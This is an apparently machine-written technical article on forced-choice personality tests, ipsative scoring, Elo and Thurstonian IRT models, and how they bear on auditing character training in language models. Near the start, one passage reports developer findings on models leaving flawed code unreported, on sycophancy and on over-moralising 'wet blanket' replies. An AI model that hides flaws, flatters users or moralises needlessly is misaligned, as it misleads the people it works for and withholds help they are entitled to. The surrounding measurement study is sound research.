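# Forced-choice trait scores and the comparison of character across language models

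## What a forced-choice trait test records

In a forced-choice test, the respondent must choose between two or more options, or rank them, instead of rating each one separately. Psychologists use these tests to measure personality, and researchers now also give them to language models. The respondent may then be a model, a model playing one persona, or a checkpoint, which is a version of a model saved during training.

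Much of the interest comes from character training, the part of a language model's training that shapes its manner and apparent values, such as how warm, blunt or quick to flatter it is. A lecture in the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* says that the leading laboratories do this work internally and that the public literature had left it largely unexplored as of mid-2026. Someone who audits a model after such training wants to know what changed, for example whether the model is more candid than the last one. Developers publish comparisons of this kind. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any of its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. In June it found less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or moralise too much. These are claims about levels, where a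 level is how strong a trait is in a respondent on a scale that all respondents share.

A forced-choice trait test offers a model two trait words and records which one it acts out. Thousands of repetitions give every trait a score. The scores from before training are then subtracted from the scores after it to measure how the model changed. The test doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, which is an advantage because *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that such descriptions agree only weakly with how people perceive the model. It also prevents the model from claiming every virtue at once. But subtracting the scores creates a problem that psychologists have had terms for since the 1940s.

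### Contrasts and levels

Brown, in *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*, gives a block of four statements, each of which measures a different trait. Two people have 100 points each to divide among the statements, according to how well each one describes them:

| Statement | Trait | Person X | Person Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| I pay attention to details | Conscientiousness | 40 | 5 |
| I change my mood a lot | Neuroticism | 0 | 25 |
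| I have a good word for everyone | Agreeableness | 10 | 60 |
| I catch on to things quickly | Openness | 50 | 10 |

In many questionnaires, respondents choose only the statement that is most true of them and the one that is least true. Traditional scoring awards 2 points to the "most" statement, 0 to the "least" and 1 to each of the others, so Person X would get 2 for openness and 0 for neuroticism. Under either scheme, the points in a block add up to a fixed sum, 100 or 4. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) explains that everyone therefore finishes the test with the same total, whatever they chose.

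Person X gave openness 50 points and Person Y gave it 10, but X may still be less open than Y. The 50 points record only that openness came out ahead of three other traits in X. The block measures the difference between two traits' strengths within one respondent. *Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022) gives a starker example, in which two people rank three occupations in the same order, though one would love all three and the other dreads them all.

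In 1944 the psychologist Raymond Cattell coined the word "ipsative", from the Latin *ipse*, "himself", for scores of this kind. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, explains that Cattell distinguished three kinds of unit: raw units, which depend on no other score; normative units, which depend on other people's scores; and ipsative units, which depend on the same person's other scores. Clemans used a stricter definition, suggested by Paul Horst, under which scores are ipsative if every person's scores add up to the same total. In current terms, an ipsative score shows a trait's strength only relative to the same respondent's other traits, while a normative score shows it relative to other respondents. Ipsative scores that also meet Horst's condition are called fully ipsative.

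Converting contrasts to levels requires a shared origin, or zero point, and a shared unit. Suppose the kitchen in one house is five degrees warmer than the hall, and the kitchen in another is eight degrees warmer than its hall. Without a shared origin, we can't tell which kitchen is warmer, because the halls may differ in temperature. If one thermometer uses Celsius and the other Fahrenheit, we can't even compare the two differences until we convert them to the same unit.

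### The trait test in *Open Character Training*

Maiya and colleagues devised their test to check the effects of their own training method. They trained each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) into 11 personas, using a short list of first-person statements for each persona. They describe one persona, "flourishing", as a candid assistant that tells hard truths, so the auditor's question about candour is reasonable to ask of these models.

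Each trial begins with two words drawn at random from a list of 144 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". Both go into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt tells the model to pick one of the two traits and express it throughout the conversation. It adds that the model need not state or justify its choice, because that would be jarring for the user. The model then answers a user message picked at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A second model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the answer and judges which trait the first model picked. That trait scores a win over the other. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), one of the co-authors, compares the test to a tournament of thousands of head-to-head match-ups and expects tests of this sort to become common practice.

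Maiya and colleagues collected 25,000 such judgments, computed an Elo score for each trait, and ran the experiment under three wordings of the instruction to see how stable the preferences are. The model had to choose the trait it "would most like to adopt", the one that "feels most like you", or one at random. However, changing the wording also changes the question. "Feels most like you" is close to the questions in human questionnaires, while "would most like to adopt" is about an aspiration, and a person can answer those two quite differently.

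The model does not state which trait it chose, so the data consist of the judge's verdicts, and the scores include the judge's errors. Suppose a model picks "direct" over "gentle" 90% of the time and the judge names the wrong trait in one trial out of ten, at random. The recorded win rate falls to 82%, and the gap between the two traits shrinks from about 382 Elo points to about 263. Errors that favour particular words would be worse, because they would move those words up or down the ranking. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also served as the teacher whose answers the trained models learned to imitate, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as classifiers may introduce bias and circularity. They suggest human raters and other judge models as a check.

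The word "candid" is not on the list. The closest words are "direct", "blunt", "straightforward" and "factual", and an auditor would have to decide which of them to use to measure candour. Their scores could easily diverge. For example, training a model to deliver hard truths kindly might raise its score for "direct" and lower its score for "blunt".

### How dense the data are

With 144 traits, there are 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 different pairs, so 25,000 judgments average about 2.4 per pair. If pairs are drawn uniformly at random, roughly 900 will never be drawn. Two or three trials per pair are too few to estimate directly how often, for example, "direct" beats "gentle".

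Single traits are much better covered. Each judgment involves two traits, so each trait appears about 347 times, against nearly all of its 143 possible opponents. If the opponents' scores are treated as known, the standard error of a trait's Elo score is roughly 19 points when it wins about half its contests, and larger when it nearly always wins or loses. A shift of 200 points after training would be much larger than that error, so sampling error is a minor worry for the auditor. The doubt is about what such a shift measures.

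### From choices to Elo scores

The link between sparse pairs and usable scores is a model of choice. In the tradition that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, each option has a utility for the respondent, an unobserved pull, and the respondent takes the option whose utility is higher at that moment. Utilities fluctuate from one occasion to the next, so the model yields a probability. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the average utilities of traits $i$ and $j$ for one respondent, then

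$$P(i \text{ over } j) = F(u_i - u_j)$$

where $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two utilities are equal. With the logistic curve for $F$ this is the Bradley–Terry model, and Thurstone's own version uses the normal curve. The formula is what lets a trait's score draw on all 347 of its appearances: if "direct" usually beats "formal" and "formal" usually beats "gentle", the model has a prediction for "direct" against "gentle" even where the two never met.

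An Elo score, named after the chess master Arpad Elo, is the same utility on a different ruler. With a logistic $F$, the conversion is

$$R_i = c + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, u_i$$

so that one step of utility is worth about 174 Elo points. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gap of 100 means that the higher trait wins about 64% of the time. The constant $c$ is pure convention. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between objects that AI models designed, sets it to 1000, and Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, set it to 1500. The choice makes no difference to any prediction, because only the difference between two ratings enters the formula. There is also more than one way to compute the scores. The chess method updates ratings game by game, and its results can depend on the order of the games, as *SciArena* (2025) points out; fitting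 the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons at once removes that dependence.

Elo scores are known for comparing language models, so the trait scores are easy to misread. On a chatbot leaderboard, the models are the players, and their ratings lie on one scale because they meet directly or through common opponents. In the trait test, the traits are the players, and each respondent has a separate tournament. "Direct" in the old checkpoint never plays "direct" in the new one. If the ratings in each tournament average 1000, the 144 traits total 144,000 points in every respondent. This fixed total is Horst's condition for fully ipsative scores. Training therefore cannot raise every trait's score, even if it strengthened every trait.

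Like the origin, the unit can differ between checkpoints. Utility is measured relative to the randomness in the respondent's own choices, so a checkpoint that chooses more consistently gets wider gaps between its traits. The way judges record outcomes can also stretch the scale. Kargi and Salinas had eight language models judge contests among 55 chatbots and compared the resulting Elo scores with scores from human votes. The judges got the order largely right, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average because the gaps between chatbots were too large. Kargi and Salinas attribute most of this error to counting a narrow win the same as a decisive one. The trait test also records each answer only as a win or a loss.

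### How this differs from a human questionnaire

One difference, apart from the judge, between the trait test and the questionnaires for which psychologists developed their theory is that each trait word is its own item. A human questionnaire measures conscientiousness indirectly, through many statements, and the analyst estimates how closely each statement is related to the trait. In the trait test, the word "blunt" is the only item for bluntness. If a model avoids the word because it sounds like a fault, the bluntness score drops, and no other item can show that the word was the reason.

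The other is repetition. *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires* (Kreitchmann, Abad and Sorrel, 2021) gives the example of a questionnaire of 30 pairs made from 60 statements. Its model requires that no statement appear in more than one pair, and a person typically answers each pair once. Each person supplies so little data that the analyst has to pool many people's answers to estimate the statements' properties. A language model can answer thousands of times without tiring or remembering earlier answers, and each word appears hundreds of times, paired with different words. One checkpoint therefore supplies enough data for a complete scale of its own, which one person usually can't do in human testing. But this also means that nothing in the procedure ties one checkpoint's scale to the next one's.

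There are four views on what to do with such data. Critics of ipsative scoring, whose arguments Brown and Maydeu-Olivares summarise, hold that the scores are only relative and that comparing respondents on them is meaningless. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares attribute the problem to the scoring, not the format. They hold that trait levels can be recovered from the same choices with a Thurstonian IRT model, which explains each choice by the difference between two utilities, each of which depends on a trait. Others would tie the separate scales together by adding an anchor (an option, item, trait or respondent whose position is known or fixed), much as ValueArena (2026), a project that measures the character of language models, ties its Elo scores to a fixed point. Still others compare only the shape of profiles and not their levels, as Maiya and colleagues do when they correlate the trait rankings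 of different models.

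## The view that forced-choice scores are relative only

The objection to comparing people on such scores is older than the word "ipsative". The psychologists Allport and Vernon raised it against their own test, the Study of Values, which measures six values, including the theoretical, aesthetic and religious. In the test's manual, which Clemans quotes, they warned that a person can score high on one value only by scoring lower on others. The scores therefore show how important each value is relative to the other five, not how much "value energy" the person has in total. An apathetic person's strongest value may be weaker than the weakest value of someone who cares intensely about everything.

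In an example from Hicks (1970), retold by Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, a group of scientists may get a low average score on an aesthetic scale simply because their theoretical scores are very high. Suppose the scientists stand at 9 on the theoretical value and 6 on the other five, while everyone else stands at 6 on all six. The scientists' own average is 6.5, so their aesthetic score comes out half a point below it, while other people's aesthetic score equals their average. The scientists look less interested in beauty, although both groups are equally interested. A larger sample of scientists wouldn't help, because every scientist's score is distorted in the same way.

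According to Hontangas, in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn (1988) and Closs (1996) accept ipsative scores for comparing traits within one person, which is useful in counselling, but reject them for choosing between job applicants. An employer can't tell from such scores which of two applicants is more conscientious.

Meade (2004) showed that this matters in practice. Job applicants had answered in both formats, and an employer would have made very different selections from their forced-choice scores than from their ratings. The test had only eight scales, which becomes important below. Meade also argued that the usual way of adding up points does not reflect how people choose between statements. Defenders of the format later took up this criticism, but the critics' main claim also holds for scores from a proper model of choice.

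### Why more data cannot reveal the level

Under Thurstone's rule, which Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, applies to questionnaires, a choice depends only on the difference between two utilities. Let $u_{mi}$ be the average utility of trait $i$ for respondent $m$. Now add a constant $c_m$ to every one of that respondent's utilities. The probability that the respondent picks trait $i$ over trait $k$ becomes

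$$F\big((u_{mi}+c_m)-(u_{mk}+c_m)\big)=F(u_{mi}-u_{mk})$$

The constant cancels, and every choice probability stays as it was. If $w_{ik}$ is the number of times that trait $i$ beat trait $k$, the probability of a whole series of independent choices is

$$L=\prod_{i\neq k}F(u_{mi}-u_{mk})^{w_{ik}}$$

This doesn't contain $c_m$ either. Any set of answers is equally probable whatever the value of $c_m$, so no amount of data can determine it. Each respondent can have a different constant, so the levels of two respondents are not comparable.

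Suppose two models have utilities for "warm", "candid" and "sarcastic" of (5, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 0), measured in logits, the unit of utility in the logistic model. Both models pick "warm" over "candid" 73% of the time, "candid" over "sarcastic" 73% of the time, and "warm" over "sarcastic" 88% of the time. If the scores average 1000, both models get Elo scores of 1174, 1000 and 826. Yet the first model is stronger by three logits on every trait, and its weakest trait is stronger than the second model's strongest. The first model corresponds to Allport and Vernon's passionate person, and the second to their apathetic person.

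Increasing the number of trials from 25,000 to 25 million would only estimate the same three scores more precisely. Ranking traits in larger blocks wouldn't help, since adding a constant to all the utilities leaves their order unchanged. Adding more trait words wouldn't help either, as long as the constant applies to the new words too. Maiya and colleagues found that the most common trait score was roughly 1000 in all three of their untrained models. We would expect this if every trait starts its tournament at 1000, and it isn't evidence that the three models have equally strong characters.

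### One trait changes and three scores move

The same problem affects comparisons between two checkpoints of one model. Suppose a model stands at 2 logits on each of the three traits before training. Training makes it much less sarcastic and changes nothing else.

| | Warm | Candid | Sarcastic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level before training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Level after training | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
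| Centred score before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred score after | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Change in Elo points | +174 | +174 | −347 | 0 |

To centre the scores, we subtract the checkpoint's own average from each level. Before training the average is 2, so all three centred scores are 0. After training it is (2 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 1, so "warm" and "candid" each score 2 − 1 = 1 and "sarcastic" scores −1 − 1 = −2. At about 174 Elo points per logit, "warm" and "candid" each rise by 174 points and "sarcastic" falls by 347.

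Only the model's sarcasm changed, but an auditor who subtracts the old scores from the new ones would report that the model has become warmer and more candid. The choices are accurate. Before training, every pair splits evenly. Afterwards, "warm" and "candid" still split evenly, and each beats "sarcastic" about 95% of the time. The auditor has mistaken a change in a relative score for a change in the level of a trait.

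The auditor can't correct the mistake by analysing the data further, because different changes in the traits would have produced the same choices. The model could have ended at (3, 3, 0), with "warm" and "candid" up by one logit each and "sarcastic" down by two, which is what the Elo changes seem to describe. It could have ended at (5, 5, 2), with "sarcastic" unchanged and the other two traits much stronger. It could also have ended at (0, 0, −3), which would mean it became less candid even though its candour score went up. The auditor can safely report that "warm" and "candid" each gained three logits, or 521 Elo points, on "sarcastic", and that neither gained on the other.

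Clemans constructed a similar case with ten fictitious students and four attributes. The fourth attribute was educational stage, which was the same for all of them because they were all first-year graduate students. After he made each student's scores add up to 100, this attribute varied the most, with a standard deviation of 7.3 against 3.7 or less for the other three. All of that variation came from the other attributes, because a student who did well on them had to get a low score on the fourth.

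### What a fixed total does to correlations

Researchers also use trait scores to find out which traits go together and which ones predict an outcome. A fixed total distorts both answers, and the algebra is short. Let $y_1,\dots,y_k$ be a respondent's scores on $k$ traits, and let them add up to the same constant $K$ for everyone. A constant doesn't vary, so its covariance with any score is zero:

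$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(y_i,\sum_{j}y_j\Big)=\mathrm{Var}(y_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j)=0$$

Each trait's covariances with the other traits must therefore add up to minus its own variance. Adding these equations for all $k$ traits shows that the full table of variances and covariances sums to zero. If all the traits have the same variance, we can divide by it, which turns the covariances into correlations $r_{ij}$:

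$$1+\sum_{j\neq i}r_{ij}=0$$

There are $k-1$ correlations in the sum, so their average is

$$\bar r=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With two traits, the scores correlate at −1, and with three, the average correlation is −0.5, whatever the real relationships between the traits. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* (Merk, Schlotz and Falter, 2017) examines a questionnaire that asks people to rank seven statements at a time, one for each of seven value systems. If the scales have equal variances, simple scoring of the ranks forces an average correlation of −0.17 between them.

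Clemans proved that if the traits themselves all correlate with one another to the same degree, for instance because some people have stronger personalities all round, the ipsative scores have exactly the same correlations as they would if the traits were unrelated. Whatever the traits have in common is therefore lost from the data.

The same step works for an outcome $z$ from outside the test, such as job performance:

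$$\sum_i\mathrm{Cov}(z,y_i)=\mathrm{Cov}(z,K)=0$$

Psychologists call the correlation between a test score and an outcome a validity coefficient. When everyone's scores have the same total and the scales have equal variances, these coefficients must add up to zero, so if some traits predict the outcome positively, others must appear to predict it negatively. Clemans illustrated this with six ordinary ability and achievement tests taken by 129 students who entered the University of Washington in 1953. He calculated what would happen if every student's scores had the same total, then compared how well the original and equal-total scores predicted grades over the first two years.

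| Test | Correlation with grades, ordinary scores | Correlation with grades, ipsative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.487 | 0.228 |
| Mechanical knowledge | −0.018 | −0.369 |
| Spelling | 0.328 | 0.005 |
| Mathematics | 0.309 | −0.024 |
| Social studies | 0.529 | 0.320 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.309 | −0.023 |

Mechanical knowledge was almost unrelated to grades, but its ipsative score correlates negatively with them. Mathematics seems to lose its value as a predictor in ipsative form. The best weighted combination of all six ipsative scores correlated 0.470 with grades, which is lower than the correlation for the ordinary social studies score alone. The same problem would arise if someone correlated forced-choice trait scores with user satisfaction across many language models. Even if users preferred more of every trait, some of the scores would have to correlate negatively with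 satisfaction.

### Whether a long list of traits solves the problem

The forced correlation shrinks as the number of traits grows, which is the basis of the best-known defence of ipsative scores. In *Strengths and Limitations of Ipsative Measurement*, Baron (1996) accepted that standard analyses are inappropriate for tests with few scales, or with scales that correlate strongly and positively. But Baron found that ipsative data seem robust when there are about 30 scales with low correlations between them.

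A centred score is the respondent's level on a trait minus their average level over all the traits. If everyone has nearly the same average, centring subtracts nearly the same number from everyone, and people keep their order. With 30 unrelated traits, high and low levels mostly cancel, so if each trait has a standard deviation of 1, people's averages have a standard deviation of only 0.18. Brown, in *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data*, cites Baron's estimate that fewer than one person in 100 million would be above average on all the traits or below average on all of them. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also report that in carefully designed tests of 30 or more traits, ipsative scores put people in largely the same order as ordinary scores do. This defence of ipsative scores does not apply to Meade's test, because eight scales are too few.

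A list of 144 trait words seems to satisfy Baron easily. The forced average correlation is −1/143, or about −0.007, which is negligible. The error in the sarcasm example also nearly vanishes. If "sarcastic" alone fell by three logits, its score would drop by about 517 points and every other score would rise by fewer than 4.

However, the forced correlation is a poor guide to whether the scores reflect levels. As Clemans proved, it has the same value whether the traits are unrelated or all rise and fall together. Clemans also derived the figure that matters here, the correlation across respondents between the level of a trait and its ipsative score. If the $k$ traits have equal variances and every pair correlates to the same degree $a$, it is

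$$r=\sqrt{\frac{(k-1)(1-a)}{k}}$$

The table gives some values.

| Number of traits | Forced average correlation | Level with score, $a=0$ | Level with score, $a=0.3$ | Level with score, $a=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 8 | −0.14 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 30 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 144 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Lengthening the list from 30 traits to 144 gains almost nothing. As $k$ grows, the correlation approaches $\sqrt{1-a}$, not 1, so the remaining error depends on how strongly the traits correlate with each other. Suppose the levels follow a normal distribution and the test measures every contrast perfectly. With 144 unrelated traits, the scores would put two randomly chosen respondents in the wrong order on a given trait about 3% of the time. If the traits correlated at 0.3, that would rise to 19%, and at 0.5 to 25%. Baron's rare case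 would also become ordinary, since with 30 traits that all correlate at 0.5, about 6% of people would be above average on every trait or below average on every trait.

Baron's defence therefore needs fairly independent traits, as Baron said. The 144 words don't look independent. "Warm", "loving", "gentle", "empathetic" and "supportive" are close in meaning, and so are "methodical", "systematic", "structured" and "disciplined". The list also has opposites, such as "casual" and "formal" or "optimistic" and "pessimistic". If training raises one trait in such a pair as much as it lowers the other, the average doesn't move. But Maiya and colleagues put the list together to cover a broad range of interaction styles, and nothing in its design ensures that the rises and falls balance. The scores can't show whether they do, because centring removes the movement that all the traits share.

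The defence is also harder to apply to a model before and after training. Baron's argument is about populations, in which people vary for countless reasons and few are extreme on everything. An auditor comparing two checkpoints needs to know that a particular training run did not change the model's average across traits. Character training deliberately pushes a model towards traits that belong together. Maiya and colleagues report that their "flourishing" and "loving" personas both favoured broadly positive traits over negative ones such as arrogance. After training with the "loving" persona, the trait scores of all three models also spread out widely. More consistent choosing could explain part of that spread, but it suggests that training moved many traits and not just a few.

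Suppose training raises 40 of the 144 traits by two logits each and leaves the other 104 unchanged. The average rises by 0.56 logits, or about 97 Elo points. Measured against that average, the 40 traits appear to gain about 251 points instead of their true 347, and each of the 104 unchanged traits appears to fall by 97. That apparent fall is about five times the sampling error of a typical trait score, so an auditor would take it for a real decline.

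This matters for one of the main findings of Maiya and colleagues. The statements they trained on describe only desired behaviour, yet traits opposed to that behaviour lost points in every case. They take this as a sign that the training works on the persona as a whole. But the total is fixed, so some traits have to lose points whenever others gain them. If training had only strengthened the desired traits, all the other words would have lost points equally, whether they were opposed to the persona or unrelated to it. When "arrogant" falls much further than an unrelated word such as "historical", that is evidence that training weakened arrogance relative to the unrelated word, but it doesn't establish that the model is less arrogant than before.

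On this evidence the critics are right about the trait test as it stands. Each word is its own item, so the proof applies directly to its Elo score. The case is less clear for a human questionnaire, because some of its statements depend on their trait more strongly than others do. If a person's traits all rose by the same amount, the utilities of the statements would rise by different amounts, and the choices would change. The Thurstonian reply relies on this effect. But Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *Fitting a Thurstonian IRT model to forced-choice data using Mplus*, acknowledge that when the statements in a block depend on their traits equally strongly, only the differences between traits remain in the data.

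## The view that a better response model recovers levels

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares accept nearly all of the critics' complaints about ipsative scores, but they attribute these problems to the way analysts add up the points. Traditional scoring treats a statement that a person ranks first as though the person had rated it highly, when the ranking shows only that the person preferred it to the other statements in its block. Someone may rank one conscientious statement first in its block and another last simply because the second appeared with more appealing statements. The points make these two answers look inconsistent. A model of how people choose would produce different scores from the same answers. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares conclude that the problem of ipsative data "has been effectively solved".

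This view is now common among forced-choice specialists. Kreitchmann and colleagues also attribute ipsative scores to inadequate modelling, and *A Deep Learning-Based Latent Trait Model for Forced-Choice Personality Assessment* describes scores from suitable models as comparable between individuals. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* describes the Thurstonian IRT model as the most popular of these models.

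The proof that a constant cancels out of a respondent's utilities still holds under the Thurstonian model. But the model treats the utility of a statement as an indicator of a trait, and estimates the trait rather than the utility.

### Building the Thurstonian IRT model

Item response theory (IRT) links the probability of an answer to the respondent's traits and to the properties of the item. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, begin with the utility of a single item. If item $i$ measures trait $a$, its utility for a respondent is

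$$u_i=\mu_i+\lambda_i\theta_a+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the item's average appeal across respondents, and $\theta_a$ is the respondent's level on the trait. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much utility rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error $\varepsilon_i$, with variance $\psi_i^2$, covers everything else that affects the item's appeal to this respondent. "I keep my paperwork in order" has a positive loading on conscientiousness, and "I struggle to organize my paperwork" has a negative one.

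The respondent prefers item $i$ to item $k$, which measures trait $b$, when $u_i$ is larger than $u_k$. The difference is

$$u_i-u_k=(\mu_i-\mu_k)+\lambda_i\theta_a-\lambda_k\theta_b+(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_k)$$

If the errors are independent and follow normal distributions, the variance of their difference is $\psi_i^2+\psi_k^2$, and the probability of the choice is

$$P(i\text{ over }k)=\Phi\left(\frac{-\gamma_{ik}+\lambda_i\theta_a-\lambda_k\theta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2+\psi_k^2}}\right)$$

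where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The threshold $\gamma_{ik}=-(\mu_i-\mu_k)$ replaces the two averages, because only their difference affects the choice. For larger blocks, the analyst breaks the ranking into pairs. A full ranking of four statements gives six comparisons, and choosing only the "most" and "least" fitting statements gives five of the six.

Traits have no natural zero or unit, so the analyst gives each trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population of respondents. A level of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average respondent. The errors have no natural unit either, so the analyst fixes the error variance of one item in each block, or of every item if the blocks are pairs.

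Estimation starts from the answers of the whole sample. For example, people who choose the conscientious statement in one block may also tend to choose the conscientious statement in another. The software computes many such correlations between choices, then estimates the loadings, error variances and trait correlations that best reproduce them. A single respondent's answers can't provide this information, however long the test, because the loadings describe how utilities vary between respondents.

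To score a respondent, the software then holds the item properties fixed and finds the combination of trait levels that best accounts for their answers, under the assumption that traits are normally distributed in the population. When the answers are not very informative, this assumption pulls the estimate towards the population average.

### How choices can contain information about levels

Suppose one respondent stands at 1 on both of two traits and another stands at −1 on both. Their traits differ in level, but the contrast between the two traits is zero in each of them. With a threshold of 0 and an error scale (the denominator in the formula) of 1, the model predicts how often each respondent picks the first item of a pair:

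| Pair | Loadings | Respondent at (1, 1) | Respondent at (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally keyed, equal loadings | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equally keyed, unequal loadings | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Mixed keyed | 1 and −1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the first pair, the two utilities rise and fall together, so the respondents can't be distinguished by their choices. In the second pair, the first statement's utility depends more strongly on its trait, so it rises more when the trait level is high and falls more when it is low. The mixed-keyed pair combines a statement that suits people high on the first trait with one that suits people low on the second. Someone high on both traits will almost always choose the first statement.

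If every trait of a respondent rises by $c$, the difference between the two utilities changes by

$$c(\lambda_i-\lambda_k)$$

With equal loadings this is zero. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, it is a tenth of $c$, and the two respondents would pick the first item 54% and 46% of the time. A person who answers each pair once gives very little evidence about a difference that small. Mixed keying makes the gap between loadings large, which is why Brown and Maydeu-Olivares advise test designers to include both equally keyed and mixed keyed pairs. Equally keyed pairs mainly measure the difference between two traits, and mixed keyed pairs mainly measure their sum. For example, if the difference is 0 and the sum is 2, both traits must be 1.

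Brown uses this reasoning to answer the psychologist Ulf Böckenholt, who showed in 2004 that comparisons can't reveal the origin of a respondent's utilities. Brown agrees, but replies that a questionnaire is meant to measure the traits behind the utilities, and that the origin of those traits can generally be recovered. For this to work, any shift in the traits must change at least one contrast. Equivalently, the matrix of the comparisons' loadings on the traits must have full rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others.

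Brown gives two cases that fail the rank condition. In the first, all the items within each block have equal loadings, so raising every trait by the same amount changes no choice. In the second, the loadings differ between traits, but all the items for any one trait have the same loading. Raising each trait $a$ by $c/\lambda_a$ then raises every utility by $c$, which again changes no choice. The rank condition shows only whether a level is recoverable in principle. Loadings as close as 0.80 and 0.79 can satisfy it and still leave the level almost impossible to estimate.

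A pair can also contain two statements about the same trait. The trait's contribution to the difference in utilities is then $(\lambda_i-\lambda_k)\theta_a$, so the choice depends on the level of that trait alone. If both statements have the same positive loading, this contribution is zero and the pair is useless. The designer has to combine a strong indicator of the trait with a weak one, or with one that has a negative loading.

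Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also hold that equally keyed items are enough when a test measures many traits that are not strongly correlated. This view rests partly on the same reason as Baron's defence of ipsative scores, so the doubts about applying that defence to language models apply here too.

### The Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested their claim on a commercial questionnaire for sales and customer service staff. It measures 16 traits, such as "persuasive", "modest" and "detail conscious", with 128 statements in 32 blocks of four. People rate each statement in a block from 1 to 5 and then choose the one most like them and the one least like them, so the same people answer the same statements in both formats. The main sample had 610 respondents, of whom 255 were job applicants and the rest took part in return for feedback.

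A second sample of 219 call centre operators included an outcome measured outside the test, the bonus each operator received for job performance that year. This sample was too small to estimate the item properties well, so Brown and Maydeu-Olivares used the properties they had estimated from the sample of 610.

| | Ipsative scores | Thurstonian scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's average over 16 traits | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
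| Average correlation between traits | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Median reliability | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Average correlation with bonus | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The first row shows that the total is no longer fixed. Under ipsative scoring, everyone's average over the 16 traits was close to zero. The Thurstonian averages ranged from −1.22 to 1.03, so people could score high or low on most traits at once. One respondent's self-ratings were below average on most traits. Ipsative scoring raised most of this person's trait scores to offset a few very low ones, while the Thurstonian profile stayed close to the ratings.

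A wide spread of averages doesn't show that people with high averages really have higher trait levels overall. If each person's sixteen scores were unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, their averages would still have a standard deviation of 0.25. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares compare the distributions of the averages but don't report how well each person's average from choices agrees with their average from ratings.

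The results for the bonus are more persuasive, because the bonus is independent of both formats. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares expected all 16 traits to help performance, but ipsative scoring gave "flexible" a correlation of −0.21 with the bonus, compared with 0.09 from the ratings. In the Thurstonian scores it was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The five Thurstonian correlations that could be distinguished from zero were all positive, and the highest was 0.26, for both "detail conscious" and "conscientious". The model removed the misleading negative results, although its correlations were lower on average than those from ratings.

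Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't measurement error, also improved. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares note that their reliability figures for the Thurstonian scores are probably slightly too high, because the calculation treats comparisons within a block as independent. Some of the gain came from the scoring method, which uses a person's answers on related traits to make each estimate more precise.

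IRT scoring hardly changed the agreement between choices and ratings. Across traits, the median correlation between people's scores from the two formats was 0.68 with traditional scoring of both and 0.70 with IRT scoring of both. By Clemans's formula, with 16 traits that correlate at 0.22, perfectly measured contrasts would correlate about 0.86 with levels. If that loss was the only thing the model had to repair, full recovery should have raised the agreement from 0.68 to about 0.8. This rough calculation treats ratings as a fair measure of levels, but some people agree with everything, which raises all their ratings together and would make the choices look less accurate than they are. Still, the model seems to have recovered only a modest part of the missing information about each trait.

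The questionnaire's design helps explain this. All 128 statements are positively keyed, so information about levels had to come from unequal loadings and the assumptions about the population. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares acknowledge that the test was not designed to get the most from their model.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares had earlier built a test that followed their own advice. It measured the Big Five personality traits with 60 statements in blocks of three, and half of the comparisons were mixed keyed. The 438 British volunteers also rated every statement. Correlations between scores from choices and scores from ratings ranged from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.82 for extraversion. These are a little higher than the 0.52 to 0.79 found for the customer service questionnaire, but the tests differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to keying alone. Reliability was about 0.1 lower for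 choices than for ratings. Simulations can test the model more directly than either study because the true levels are known.

### Calibrating each statement on its own

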